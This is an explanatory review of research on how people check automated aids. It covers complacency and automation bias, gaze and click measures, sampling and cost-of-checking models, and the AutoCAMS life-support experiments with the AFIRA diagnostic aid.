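# Measuring how people check automated aids: raw-data sampling, gaze, clicks, source checks and time

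## Why the decision alone does not show whether anyone checked

An automated aid is any system that monitors, diagnoses, recommends or writes for a person. Examples include smoke alarms, software that warns doctors about drug interactions, and language models that answer questions or draft programs. With many aids, a person decides whether to accept or reject the output. This protects against the aid's mistakes only if the person sometimes compares the output with raw data, meaning information that does not depend on the aid, such as gauge readings, a patient's chart or the document a chatbot cites.

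Since the 1990s, psychologists and engineers have studied how often people check automated aids. The obvious evidence is whether a person's decision followed the aid when it was wrong. Researchers also use process measures, which record what a person does before deciding, such as which readings they open or how many seconds pass before they click "accept".

In a laboratory task described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When a valve or sensor failed, an alarm came on, an aid displayed a diagnosis, and the student had to make sure the right repair order went out. The student could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow readings and history graphs, but each stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and then remained visible for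 only ten seconds. For most faults, two to four of these readings were enough to check the diagnosis.

Suppose two students, Karin and Jonas, see the same message that an oxygen valve is leaking. Karin opens the tank level, the flow reading and the history graph, sees that each is consistent with a leak, and sends the repair order. Jonas reads the message and sends the repair order at once. The diagnosis is correct, so both repairs work and both students get full marks for their diagnoses.

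No score that rests on their decisions alone can separate them. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists the behavioural measures that researchers use with medical AI, and the review's list includes the rate of agreement with the system, the number of changed decisions and the weight of advice. The last of these expresses how far a person's judgment moves towards the aid's. For a numerical estimate it is

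weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (aid's estimate − initial estimate)

and it equals 1 for everyone who ends up at the aid's figure, whatever they looked at on the way.

Karin and Jonas make different decisions when the aid is wrong. In the experiment, each student with an aid received 18 correct diagnoses over three 40-minute blocks and then one that was wrong. The experimenters had told them that the aid was not perfectly reliable and that they should check every diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong one. They could have identified the fault from the raw data, since 13 of the 14 students who faced the same fault without an aid did so.

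According to the logs, some of the students who went wrong had opened every reading they needed, so we cannot conclude that the 18 had behaved like Jonas and the other 24 like Karin. A person can also reject an answer without having verified anything, as Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, in their review of research on chatbots.

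People also miss errors for reasons unrelated to the aid. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing scenarios. Each included one medicine that the patient should not have received, and students had easy access to a standard drug reference. When the alert software failed to flag that medicine and flagged a safe one instead, the students missed the dangerous prescription in 78% of scenarios. Without any alert software, they still missed it in 49%. So when a student and the software both miss an error, the student may have relied on the software or simply overlooked the error. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" on similar grounds, because it suggests one cause where there may be several and leads organisations towards training and new procedures that address only some of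 them.

### Monitoring, verification and two kinds of missed error

Monitoring means watching an automated process over time for signs of failure. A pilot does this by scanning the instruments while the autopilot flies, and nothing prompts any individual glance. Verification means checking one particular output against other information before accepting it, as Karin does.

Verification here means an attempt to check, which may fail. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) use the word for whatever scientists do to assess an AI agent's results, whether or not it establishes that the results are correct. Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish attempted from successful verification. Defining verification as an attempt suits measurement, because a log can record an attempt but leaves out much of what success depends on. The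 phrase "before accepting" leaves out some checking. Hugie and colleagues cite a study of 21 programmers who kept verifying a coding assistant's suggestions after clicking "accept".

When monitoring or verification fails, the person misses the aid's error. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two types. An omission error happens when the person doesn't notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid, either without verifying it or despite contrary information from elsewhere.

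Skitka measured both in a simple flight simulation with 80 undergraduates. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges throughout. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. The aid helped on the other 88 events, where students with it averaged 83.03 correct responses, compared with 71.85 for students without it. On those 88 events, a student who watched the gauges and one who waited for announcements could give the same correct responses.

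### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency, one of two terms for too little checking, means monitoring or verifying less than a stated standard requires. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on the subject, finds three elements common to most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some norm demands, and performs worse as a result. Where the norm should come from is disputed. Researchers have often measured only the last element, by whether a person misses the aid's error or detects it slowly. This measure counts a diligent person as complacent if they opened every reading but misunderstood one. It also doesn't count Jonas as complacent while his aid keeps working, however little he checks.

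Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of looking for information and thinking it through oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term in the 1990s, described it, as quoted by Lyell and colleagues, as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort. Jonas's rule is that the message on the screen is probably right, and it works for 18 faults in a row. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* extends the idea to language models, arguing that a fluent recommendation makes a clinician less likely to work out an alternative.

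Policy writers tend to define automation bias more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as an individual's tendency to over-rely on an automated system. Counting the wrong outputs that people accepted might seem to measure automation bias under that definition, but it cannot do so under Mosier and Skitka's, because theirs concerns what a person did about the available information, which a count of decisions does not record.

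The idea of complacency came from research on monitoring, and that of automation bias from research on decision aids. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, argued that the two overlap. Earlier writers had treated automation bias as a special case of decision bias, in which a person has conflicting information and gives too much weight to what comes from the aid. In Parasuraman and Manzey's analysis, automation bias also depends on attention, through processes similar to those behind complacency. An operator who stops scanning the gauges during monitoring and a user who accepts an aid's diagnosis without checking it against the data have both withdrawn attention from the raw data.

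Automation bias and complacency overlap only partly. Someone who studies all the readings, sees that they contradict the aid and sides with the aid anyway shows automation bias without complacency. But to the extent that Parasuraman and Manzey are right, a record of where attention went is evidence about both. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, though it may still be reduced. Manzey and colleagues report from earlier studies that people who had experienced a failure of the aid, for instance during training, were less inclined to accept its diagnoses without properly verifying them.

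### From a log entry to a caught error

Process measures fall into four families:

- Items opened: which pieces of raw data the person brought into view, on an interface that hides each one until the person asks for it.
- Gaze: where on a display the eyes rested, and for how long.
- Clicks and source checks: which links, files or searches the person opened in order to test an output.
- Time: how long the person took between the appearance of the output and the decision to accept or reject it.

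None of these measures records thinking. They show that a person accessed the raw data. To conclude that the person was guarding against errors, a researcher has to infer from access that the person paid attention to the data, from attention that they took the data in and compared them with the aid's output, and from that comparison that they would have caught an error if there had been one.

The log shows that Karin clicked on the flow reading and that the number was on her screen for up to ten seconds. She may have been looking at the alarm clock in the corner of the display instead. She may also have looked at the number without registering that it was too high for a leak, a lapse for which there is experimental evidence. Even if she understood the reading, it may not have been enough to identify the fault, because the most complex faults in the simulation leave two diagnoses open until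 the operator intervenes in the system and watches what happens. Or she may have seen the contradiction and trusted the aid anyway.

These losses multiply. If, for illustration, each of the three inferences after the log entry held nine times in ten, an opened reading would lead to a caught error in about 73% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). When the aid is right, there is no error to catch, so the last inference, unlike the others, is about what would have happened if the aid had been wrong. Only trials on which the aid fails can test that inference.

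Records of what a person never opened can be stronger evidence about checking than records of what they opened. Jonas never opened the flow reading and could see it nowhere else, so he cannot have compared it with the diagnosis. This inference does not hold in every setting, because a person who opens none of a chatbot's sources may already know the answer or may look it up on a phone that the researcher does not track.

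### Rare failures, frequent checks

Counting who notices when an aid fails provides little data if the aid rarely fails. In the life-support experiment, each student made only one decision that could show whether they missed an error. Eighteen of the 42 students (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 58%. Manzey and colleagues also wanted to compare three versions of the aid that automated more or less of the repair. Six, seven and five students out of 14 followed the wrong diagnosis in the three groups, which is no basis for ranking the aids. But the logs also recorded how each student checked 18 correct diagnoses, giving 756 records in all. In these records, students with the most automated version completed significantly fewer of the necessary verification steps on the most complex faults.

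Miss rates are harder to estimate outside the laboratory. A researcher needs about 96 independent failures to estimate a miss rate near 50% to within ten percentage points. If an aid errs once in every hundred outputs, the researcher has to observe about 9,600 outputs to collect that many failures.

Experimenters can plant more failures, and many do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions each and a chatbot whose initial answer was wrong on three of them. But frequent failures change how people treat the aid. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises research in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, and Manzey and colleagues found in a second experiment that a failure affected people more strongly than a run of correct diagnoses did. After the first planted error, participants know from experience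 that the aid can be wrong, so later trials no longer show how they treat an aid that has always been right.

Recording whether people check avoids this difficulty because it works even when the aid is right. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to log the pages participants visited, separately from whether they agreed with the chatbot and whether they answered correctly. Some participants always checked and others never did. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) recorded whether people who asked an AI assistant about a video then went to the video itself. With short videos, participants asked the assistant and then went to the video in 7.9% of cases when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. Counting accepted errors would have shown little about checking with the helpful assistant, because there would have been few errors to accept.

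Few studies of generative AI collect such records. All 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate examine reliance, meaning whether the output affected the person's decision, and six examine verification. Researchers who tried to make people more sceptical or careful mostly recorded whether fewer people accepted the wrong answer, and assumed that checking was the reason.

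## How much checking is enough: complacency needs a standard

If complacency means checking less than a standard requires, anyone who calls a person complacent has to state the standard. The experiment that first offered evidence of complacency lacked one. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple aircraft simulation on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel supply by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and normally reset any that showed an abnormal value. Sometimes it failed, and the participant had to notice and reset the gauge by hand.

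*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) describes a version of the same simulation in which participants had ten seconds to respond to a failure. If they didn't, the gauge reset itself and the computer recorded a miss, but nobody told them.

Reliability in these experiments means the percentage of malfunctions that the automation corrected. For some participants it stayed constant, at 87.5% or 56.25%, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of the automation's failures than participants with variable reliability. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had induced complacency.

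### From missed failures to complacency

Written out in full, the inference runs roughly as follows:

1. People whose automation had constant reliability missed more failures than people whose automation varied.
2. People with nothing else to do caught the failures easily, so anyone who looked in time could see them.
3. Therefore the people who missed more failures had looked at the gauges less often.
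4. They looked less often because the automation's steady performance had led them to rely on it.
5. They ought to have looked more often.

The experiment directly supports the claims about who missed failures and how visible the failures were. A plausible explanation for the misses is that people looked less often, which later researchers tested by repeating the task with eye trackers. The comparison between groups also gives some reason to attribute the misses to the pattern of reliability, since everyone had the same steering and fuel tasks.

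The detection scores don't support the claim that people should have looked more often. The variable group caught more failures than the constant group, but this could be because the constant group looked too little or because the variable group looked more than it needed to. The variable group also had a good reason to watch its automation closely, since it became much less reliable for ten minutes at a time. Even if everyone had looked exactly as often as their own situation warranted, the variable group might still have looked more and caught more failures.

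The definition of complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues took from NASA includes "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". To apply it, a researcher has to know how much confidence in the automation was justified.

According to Bagheri and Jamieson's summary, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed signal does not prove complacency, because even a person who samples the gauges optimally will miss some signals. To show that a person samples too little, a researcher must first specify the optimal behaviour. In 2003 Moray called a person complacent if they sample less often than is optimal, sceptical if they sample more often, and "eutactic", from the Greek for "well ordered", if they sample at the optimal rate.

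Moray and Inagaki also objected that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations). The design of the system may be at fault instead.

The same article describes a railway case, involving no automated aid, in which people judged behaviour by its outcome. In 2015 a team of track workers near Doncaster had a near miss while walking back from their work site with trains running. The whole team agreed that complacency had played a part. They had made the same walk once before without incident, so they expected no trouble the second time. If walking beside a line with trains running was complacent, it was complacent both times, but a count of near misses includes only the second.

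### How often to look at a gauge

A checking standard is the amount of checking against which a researcher compares what people do. For instruments that fluctuate continuously, the oldest candidate comes from John Senders, who studied how people watch banks of dials in the 1950s and 1960s. His participants had to detect when any pointer crossed a threshold. Some pointers moved slowly and others quickly, a property that engineers express as bandwidth, the highest frequency at which the signal varies. According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a series of evenly spaced readings captures everything about a signal of bandwidth W if the readings are close enough together:

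longest interval between looks = 1 / (2W)

If a gauge has a bandwidth of 0.05 Hz, the fastest component of its signal takes 20 seconds to complete a cycle. An operator therefore needs to look at it every 1 / (2 × 0.05) = 10 seconds (strictly, slightly more often). If the gauge fluctuates twice as fast, the operator needs to look every 5 seconds.

The rule also shows when a job is too big for one person. If each look takes one second, a 0.05 Hz gauge takes up a tenth of the operator's time. Ten of these gauges would take up all of it and leave none for steering. It would be misleading to call an operator complacent for falling behind on twelve, because the workload is impossible.

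*Expectancy or Salience?*, a later study of Senders's dial-monitoring task, recounts his argument that people do sample roughly according to bandwidth. When he had five participants watch six dials, the rate at which they glanced at a dial rose linearly with its bandwidth. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* reports that a replication with modern eye-tracking equipment confirmed his findings.

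That replication, *Visual sampling processes revisited*, also recorded where the pointers were when people looked. Participants looked at irregular intervals, and their likelihood of looking at a dial depended on its pointer's angle and speed. This makes sense if the aim is to catch threshold crossings. Suppose a pointer is 30 units below its limit and can move no faster than one unit per second. A person who has just seen it there can safely ignore it for 30 seconds, even if the bandwidth rule calls for a look every ten. A researcher who applied the rule mechanically would call this person complacent.

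Senders' rule has a more serious limitation for research on automation. It tells a person how to keep track of a signal that varies smoothly within a known bandwidth. The failures in the flight simulation were sudden, and each lasted ten seconds at most. For such faults, the interval between looks determines directly how many a person will miss. Assume that looks are brief and evenly spaced, that faults begin at random moments, and that the person always recognises a fault on seeing it. If the interval is longer than the fault, then

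share of faults caught = duration of the fault / interval between looks

Now suppose that the other tasks justify looking at the gauges only every 20 seconds. A person who does exactly that catches 10/20, or half, of the faults and misses the rest without being complacent. The table compares this person with two others.

| Interval between looks | Ten-second faults missed | Judged against a justified interval of 20 s |
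|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0% | sceptical |
| 20 s | 50% | eutactic |
| 40 s | 75% | complacent |

The complacent person misses 75%, but only 25 percentage points of that are due to complacency. A person who wasn't complacent would still miss the other 50. The 50% figure assumes perfectly regular looks. If the looks came at random moments, at the same average rate, it would rise to about 61%.

A person can also be complacent without missing anything. If the justified interval between checks were five seconds, someone who looked every ten would be doing half the required checking but would still catch every fault that lasted ten seconds. We can judge complacency from a miss rate only once we know the justified interval, which is hard to determine when several tasks compete for attention.

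Bagheri and Jamieson tried to calculate how often people should look at each task in the flight simulation. They assumed that a person can look at only one task at a time and that each look takes one second, so the three tasks share 60 looks a minute. For each task they drew a curve showing how performance improves with more frequent looks. To fit the curves, they asked people to look at a single task in time with a metronome and recorded, depending on the task, the share of failures missed, the share of time the aircraft spent outside its target area, or the share of time the fuel was outside its limits. They then looked for the division of attention that minimized the sum of the three shares, which was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. Nobody could keep this up, since people also have to look down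 at the keyboard, and Bagheri and Jamieson offer the figures as a reference for comparing strategies.

The answer was almost the same for both levels of reliability, although one would expect less reliable automation to need more watching. The two answers were close because the model scores the share of failures missed. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions, of which automation with 87.5% reliability left two for the participant to catch and automation with 56.25% reliability left seven. Missing both of the two is therefore as bad as missing all seven. If each missed failure carried its own penalty, the seven would justify more attention than the two.

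Whether a person who watches reliable automation less closely is complacent depends on how performance is scored. Looking less can be a sensible response to fewer failures if the number missed is what matters, but there is no excuse for it if only the share caught matters. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model-based analysis of eye movements from a repetition of the 1993 task, participants with constant, highly reliable automation used their attention more efficiently over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency.

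### When checking one output pays

For verification, a standard can come from comparing what a check costs with what it is likely to save. Four quantities matter:

- p, the probability that the aid's output is wrong
- d, the probability that a check finds the error if there is one
- L, the loss if the person accepts a wrong output
- c, the cost of the check

A person who accepts the output unchecked faces an expected loss of p × L. A person who checks pays c for certain and still suffers the loss when the output is wrong and the check fails to reveal it, which gives an expected cost of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is cheaper when

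c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

The left-hand side is the average loss a check prevents. The derivation assumes that finding an error prevents the whole loss and that checking never leads anyone to reject a correct output. If it sometimes did, the losses from those mistaken rejections would reduce the benefit of checking.

Suppose an aid is wrong 2% of the time, and a check takes 30 seconds and finds 90% of errors. If accepting a wrong output leads to ten minutes of rework (600 seconds), a check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 600 = 10.8 seconds on average, which is less than the 30 seconds it takes. If the rework takes an hour (3,600 seconds), a check saves 64.8 seconds on average, more than twice the time it takes. The break-even point is about 1,667 seconds of rework, or 28 minutes.

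Jonas accepts every output without checking. In 100 outputs he can expect two errors, and he misses both. If each missed error loses him ten minutes, he loses 1,200 seconds in total. Checking all 100 outputs would have taken 3,000 seconds, and he would still have lost about 120 seconds to errors he failed to find. By the cost rule he is right never to check, although he misses every error the aid makes. If each missed error loses him an hour, he loses 7,200 seconds, compared with 3,720 for someone who checks everything, and the same behaviour is complacent.

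The rule can also be applied to the parts of a check. Suppose that Karin's 30-second check consists of three ten-second readings, and that an error would lose her an hour. The tank level alone would reveal 60% of errors, adding the flow reading would raise this to 85%, and adding the history graph would raise it to 90%. The tank level then saves 43.2 seconds on average, the flow reading another 18, and the history graph another 3.6. The full check is worth doing, but the last reading takes more time than it saves. If Karin stopped after two readings, she would be eutactic by the cost rule, even though she had skipped the graph.

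### Duties, unknown error rates and task analysis

One objection to the cost rule is that many people who work with automated aids are instructed to check them. The students in the life-support experiment had been told to check every diagnosis, so a student who skipped a check disobeyed that instruction, even if the check was not worth the effort. A nurse or a pilot may have a similar duty, and saving effort would be a poor excuse for neglecting it.

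Part of this objection concerns whose losses count. Suppose the person who accepts an error loses ten minutes and a colleague loses another fifty. Someone who considers only their own time will calculate that checking saves 10.8 seconds and skip the check, but including the colleague's time raises the saving to 64.8 seconds. An instruction to check everything can correct for this. It can also spare people from estimating the stakes case by case, which they may do badly or in their own favour.

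But an instruction is a reasonable standard only if people can follow it. An employee who receives 1,000 outputs a day and must check each for 30 seconds would need more than eight hours for the checking alone. If that employee skips some checks, the records are evidence of a breach but not of carelessness, and Moray and Inagaki's complaint about blaming operators for poor design applies here too. It therefore makes sense to assess compliance with an instruction and economical use of time separately, since a person can do well on one and badly on the other.

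Users also rarely know p, the aid's error rate. An experimenter who plants the errors knows it, but the participant has to guess it from experience. Jonas has seen 18 correct diagnoses in a row. An aid that is wrong 15% of the time would still produce such a run about once in twenty attempts. With a 30-second check and a ten-minute loss, checking saves time on average once the error rate exceeds about 5.6%, so after 18 correct diagnoses Jonas still can't tell whether he should be checking. He would need about 53 in a row to rule out an error rate above 5.6% with 95% confidence.

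Experience was an even worse guide in the flight simulation, at least in the version that Bagheri and Jamieson describe. Nobody told participants about the failures they had missed, so a person who rarely looked would see few failures and could naturally conclude from this evidence that the automation was more reliable than it was.

This makes it unfair to judge people by an optimum based on the true error rate, unless the experimenter has told them that rate. It also means the simple cost rule undervalues early checks. Checking a new aid may catch an error, and it also helps the user learn how often the aid is wrong, which improves every later decision about whether to check. Checks that look sceptical when a researcher applies the rule to a single output may be sensible early in a long period of use.

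Researchers can derive the standard from a task analysis, which avoids having to estimate error rates and losses. They list the raw data a person would need to verify an output, then compare the list with what the person opened. Manzey and colleagues used this kind of standard in the life-support simulation. The same list applies to every participant, whatever they believe about the aid.

A task analysis can show that Jonas did not look at enough data to verify a diagnosis, but a researcher still needs some estimate of p and L to judge whether verifying it would have been worthwhile. The method also suits verification better than monitoring. An operator can verify a diagnosis by opening a few readings once, whereas a pilot has to keep returning to the same gauge, so anyone who wants to call the pilot complacent still has to defend a particular interval between looks.

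## Opening raw data before accepting a diagnosis

The life-support simulation that Karin and Jonas operate is called AutoCAMS 2.0. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology have used it, and an earlier version, to record what people look up before they accept a diagnosis. The experimenters choose each fault, so they can work out in advance which readings would test the aid's diagnosis. The program logs every mouse click.

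### A fault in the simulation

Five subsystems control the capsule's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. They automatically keep each value within its target range until something breaks. The version that Manzey and colleagues used had nine possible malfunctions, including blocked valves, leaks and defective sensors, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem.

When the alarm comes on, a counter shows how much time has passed since the fault began. The aid, AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent), displays its diagnosis, and the operator can open the hidden readings before sending a repair order. The repair takes 60 seconds, and meanwhile someone has to keep the affected subsystem under control. The warning light then turns green if the order was right. Otherwise it stays red, and the operator has to control the subsystem by hand until a correct repair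 is complete.

The three versions of AFIRA differ in how much of this they take over. The simplest only names the fault. Another also lists the necessary actions, which the operator then carries out. With the most automated version, the operator only has to confirm the diagnosis, and AFIRA carries out the actions.

Throughout the task, operators must also record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click as fast as they can on a "communication link" icon that appears about twice a minute. Without these extra jobs, people would have little reason to skip a check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

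### Necessary and relevant readings

Each malfunction has its own pattern of symptoms, so the researchers' task analysis identified the relevant and necessary readings for each fault. A reading is relevant if it is useful in principle for checking the diagnosis. Some relevant readings are also necessary, meaning that the operator cannot verify the diagnosis unambiguously without them.

Suppose that two faults both make the cabin's oxygen fall, and that they differ only in how the flow through a valve compares with the tank level. An operator needs both the flow reading and the tank level to tell them apart. The history graph is relevant because it shows when the oxygen began to fall, but it isn't necessary for the diagnosis because both faults would produce the same curve.

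Manzey and colleagues computed three measures from the log:

AVIS-N = necessary readings opened / all necessary readings

AVIS-R = relevant readings opened / all relevant readings

verification time = time of the first repair order − time of the alarm

AVIS stands for "automation verification information sampling". AVIS-N measures sampling completeness, the share of the necessary items that a person opened. For the most complex faults, it also counts the two interventions in the system that a full check requires.

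A reading counts only if the operator opens it between the alarm and the first repair order. This excludes readings that operators open later to control the subsystem during the repair, but it also excludes a check of the tank level made just before the alarm.

Suppose that a diagnosis has six relevant readings, of which three are necessary. Karin opens two of the necessary readings, one that is merely relevant and one that has nothing to do with the fault. She sends the repair order 18 seconds after the alarm. Her scores are

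AVIS-N = 2/3 = 67%

AVIS-R = 3/6 = 50%

and her verification time is 18 seconds. She opened four readings when three would have been enough, so a simple count of clicks would make her look thorough. But she has not verified the diagnosis. If it depends on comparing the reading she skipped with one she opened, her 67% may leave the question as open as Jonas's 0% does.

This makes averages hard to interpret. If a group's mean completeness is 90%, a tenth of the necessary steps are missing, but the mean does not show how they are distributed. At one extreme, people skip every step on a tenth of the diagnoses and check the rest completely. At the other, each incomplete check lacks only one step, so the missing steps affect as many diagnoses as possible. If every diagnosis requires n steps and mean completeness is C, the share of diagnoses with an incomplete check therefore lies between

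1 − C and n × (1 − C)

If a full check has three steps and completeness is 90%, between 10% and 30% of the diagnoses may lack a full check. With more steps or lower completeness, the upper figure can rise to at most 100%.

### Eighteen correct diagnoses

For the 18 faults that AFIRA diagnosed correctly, the 42 students with an aid opened an average of 93.5% of the raw data needed to check the diagnosis. This percentage did not change significantly over the two hours or differ significantly overall between the three versions of the aid.

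Completeness was lower when a check took more work. The last column of the table shows the bounds above applied to the means that Manzey and colleagues report.

| Complexity of the fault | Steps needed to verify the diagnosis | Mean completeness | Diagnoses with an incomplete check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | two readings | 97.6% | 2–5% |
| Medium | three or four readings | 93.1% | 7–28% |
| High | two readings and two interventions | 91.1% | 9–36% |

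Because the complex faults require more steps, the seemingly small fall from 97.6% to 91.1% could mean that the share of diagnoses students accepted without a full check rose from about one in twenty to more than one in three. These shares are upper limits, and the published means do not show how close the students came to them.

The most complex faults require interventions, which take longer than reading a number. Most students with the most automated aid opened the necessary readings for these faults but tended to skip the interventions. AFIRA carried out the repair only for this group, so these students never had to operate the controls after sending an order. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the habit of not operating the controls carried over into the students' checking.

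Unlike AVIS-N, AVIS-R fell significantly from block to block in all three groups, which means that students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary. Manzey and colleagues call this change an optimisation because the students dropped only readings they could do without, and this view fits the cost rule. But anyone who had looked only at AVIS-R would have concluded that the students were becoming complacent, even though their checking stayed steady by the AVIS-N standard.

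Verification times are harder to interpret. Students with the most automated aid took an average of 20.9 seconds to issue the correct repair order, compared with 28.3 and 28.5 seconds for the other two groups. Manzey and colleagues conclude that students with the most automated aid accepted the diagnosis more quickly, and skipping the interventions would have saved them time. However, the other two groups had to find the right order in a maintenance menu, while students with the most automated aid only had to confirm it. The measured times included using the menu, so some of the difference may be unrelated to checking.

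People also have less reason to hurry when agreeing with the aid at once doesn't start the repair any sooner. Manzey and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment with essentially the same task, in which people with the most automated aid spent more time cross-checking than others did. That aid waited for a fixed interval before acting so that the operator could veto its plan.

### Training with a faulty aid

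If people check less because the aid has always been right, seeing it fail should make them check more. The Berlin group first tested this with 24 participants. During training, AFIRA gave some of them false diagnoses, while the others were only told that it might fail. In the main session, those who had seen false diagnoses checked more thoroughly. When AFIRA finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of all participants followed it.

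In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether a different kind of failure would have the same effect. They trained 24 engineering students on ten faults. For half the students, AFIRA raised no alarm on two of the ten, and the experimenter told them after each training unit how well they had detected the faults. For the other half, AFIRA worked perfectly. Both groups knew that AFIRA could fail and had been told to cross-check. The researchers later excluded one student who had not followed the instructions.

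The missed alarms made students monitor the system more closely. In the two minutes before a fault, when everything appeared normal, students who had experienced missed alarms opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 in the other group. They were also much less likely to overlook the first fault in the main session that AFIRA missed. They had learned not to rely on AFIRA to raise an alarm, but once it displayed a diagnosis, they checked it only as thoroughly as the other group did.

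How actively people monitor between alarms therefore can't be used to measure how well they verify diagnoses. The experiment also doesn't show whether either group monitored enough, because no task analysis established how many clicks per minute were needed.

On average, these students opened 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis. This figure is not directly comparable with the 93.5% in the later experiment, which is a share of the necessary readings, so the difference does not show that the later students were far more careful. Karin's clicks also produced different scores on these two measures. In addition, these students used an earlier version of the simulation.

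In their experiment, Bahner and colleagues compared students who followed a wrong diagnosis from AFIRA with students who rejected it. AFIRA diagnosed the first nine faults correctly, then gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, which 74% of the students followed (later papers from the group give 75%). On the first nine faults, these students had opened 49% of the relevant readings, while those who later rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%.

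Only six students rejected the diagnosis, since 74% of the 23, or 17 students, accepted it. The gap didn't appear in the experiment with 42 students, where those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened about as much of the necessary data as those who didn't.

### One failure at the start

In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied the effect of a single wrong diagnosis from an aid at the start of real work, rather than during training. The same study appears again as the second experiment in the 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues. Both accounts describe 88 engineering students, 65 of them men, and give the same test results to the second decimal place, so this report counts them as one experiment.

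All 88 students used the most automated version of AFIRA. Half of them worked through four 30-minute blocks, in which AFIRA correctly diagnosed 20 faults. For 22 of these 44 students, the session began with an additional fault that AFIRA misdiagnosed. The researchers told everyone to expect five blocks, so that nobody would behave differently because the end was near.

Students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings over the 20 correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The difference was statistically significant and lasted the whole session. If we assume three necessary readings per diagnosis, students checked incompletely on between 3% and 8% of diagnoses after an early failure, and on between 8% and 24% without one.

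Verification time did not differ significantly between the groups, and a rough calculation suggests that the change in checking was too small for this measure to detect. With three necessary readings per diagnosis, a gap of 5.4 percentage points is about 0.16 readings. If each reading takes five seconds, the more careful group would need less than one extra second per diagnosis. People's times vary by far more than that from one fault to the next.

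The researchers also asked students to rate their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end, hiding the question among others about the rest of the system. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to return to its earlier level. Checking did not fall as trust came back, and according to the logs, students who trusted AFIRA again still opened nearly everything they needed. A researcher with only the questionnaire might have missed this lasting effect of the failure.

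One explanation is that the early failure gave students a habit of checking that no longer depended on how they felt about the aid. Another is that it corrected their estimate of how often AFIRA might be wrong, since a student can trust an aid and still think an error is likely enough to justify a few clicks. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also has no record of how each student checked before the early failure, so the evidence for the failure's effect comes from comparing two randomly assigned groups.

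### Checking after a night without sleep

The Berlin group tested whether tired people rely more on an aid to save effort. Of the 32 engineering students, half used the simplest version of AFIRA and half used the most automated. Each student worked one session during the day and one from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half of the students did the night session first.

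The students checked more at night. They opened 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% during the day, and took an average of 22.7 seconds, up from 19.6. AFIRA gave its only wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session. Seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night.

Slowness can't fully explain why the tired students took longer to verify, because their sampling scores show that they also opened more of the data they needed. Verification time alone would not have shown whether they were more careful or just doing the same checks more slowly, since they were slower in general. On a simple reaction test, they took 309 milliseconds at night and 293 during the day.

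This extra care had drawbacks, as students rated their effort higher at night and were slower to click on the communication icon. The researchers suggest that the students may have been compensating for the risk of making mistakes, or keeping busy to stay awake. If the second explanation is right, the finding would apply only to fairly quiet jobs, in which a tired person has time for more checks.

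### Why the scores are so high

In the experiments that used AVIS-N, average completeness was above 90% in every condition, high enough to cause a ceiling effect. A group at 97% can improve by at most three percentage points, so a researcher testing a new warning or display on that group has almost no room to show a benefit. The score also cannot distinguish careful from careless readers among people who reached 100%.

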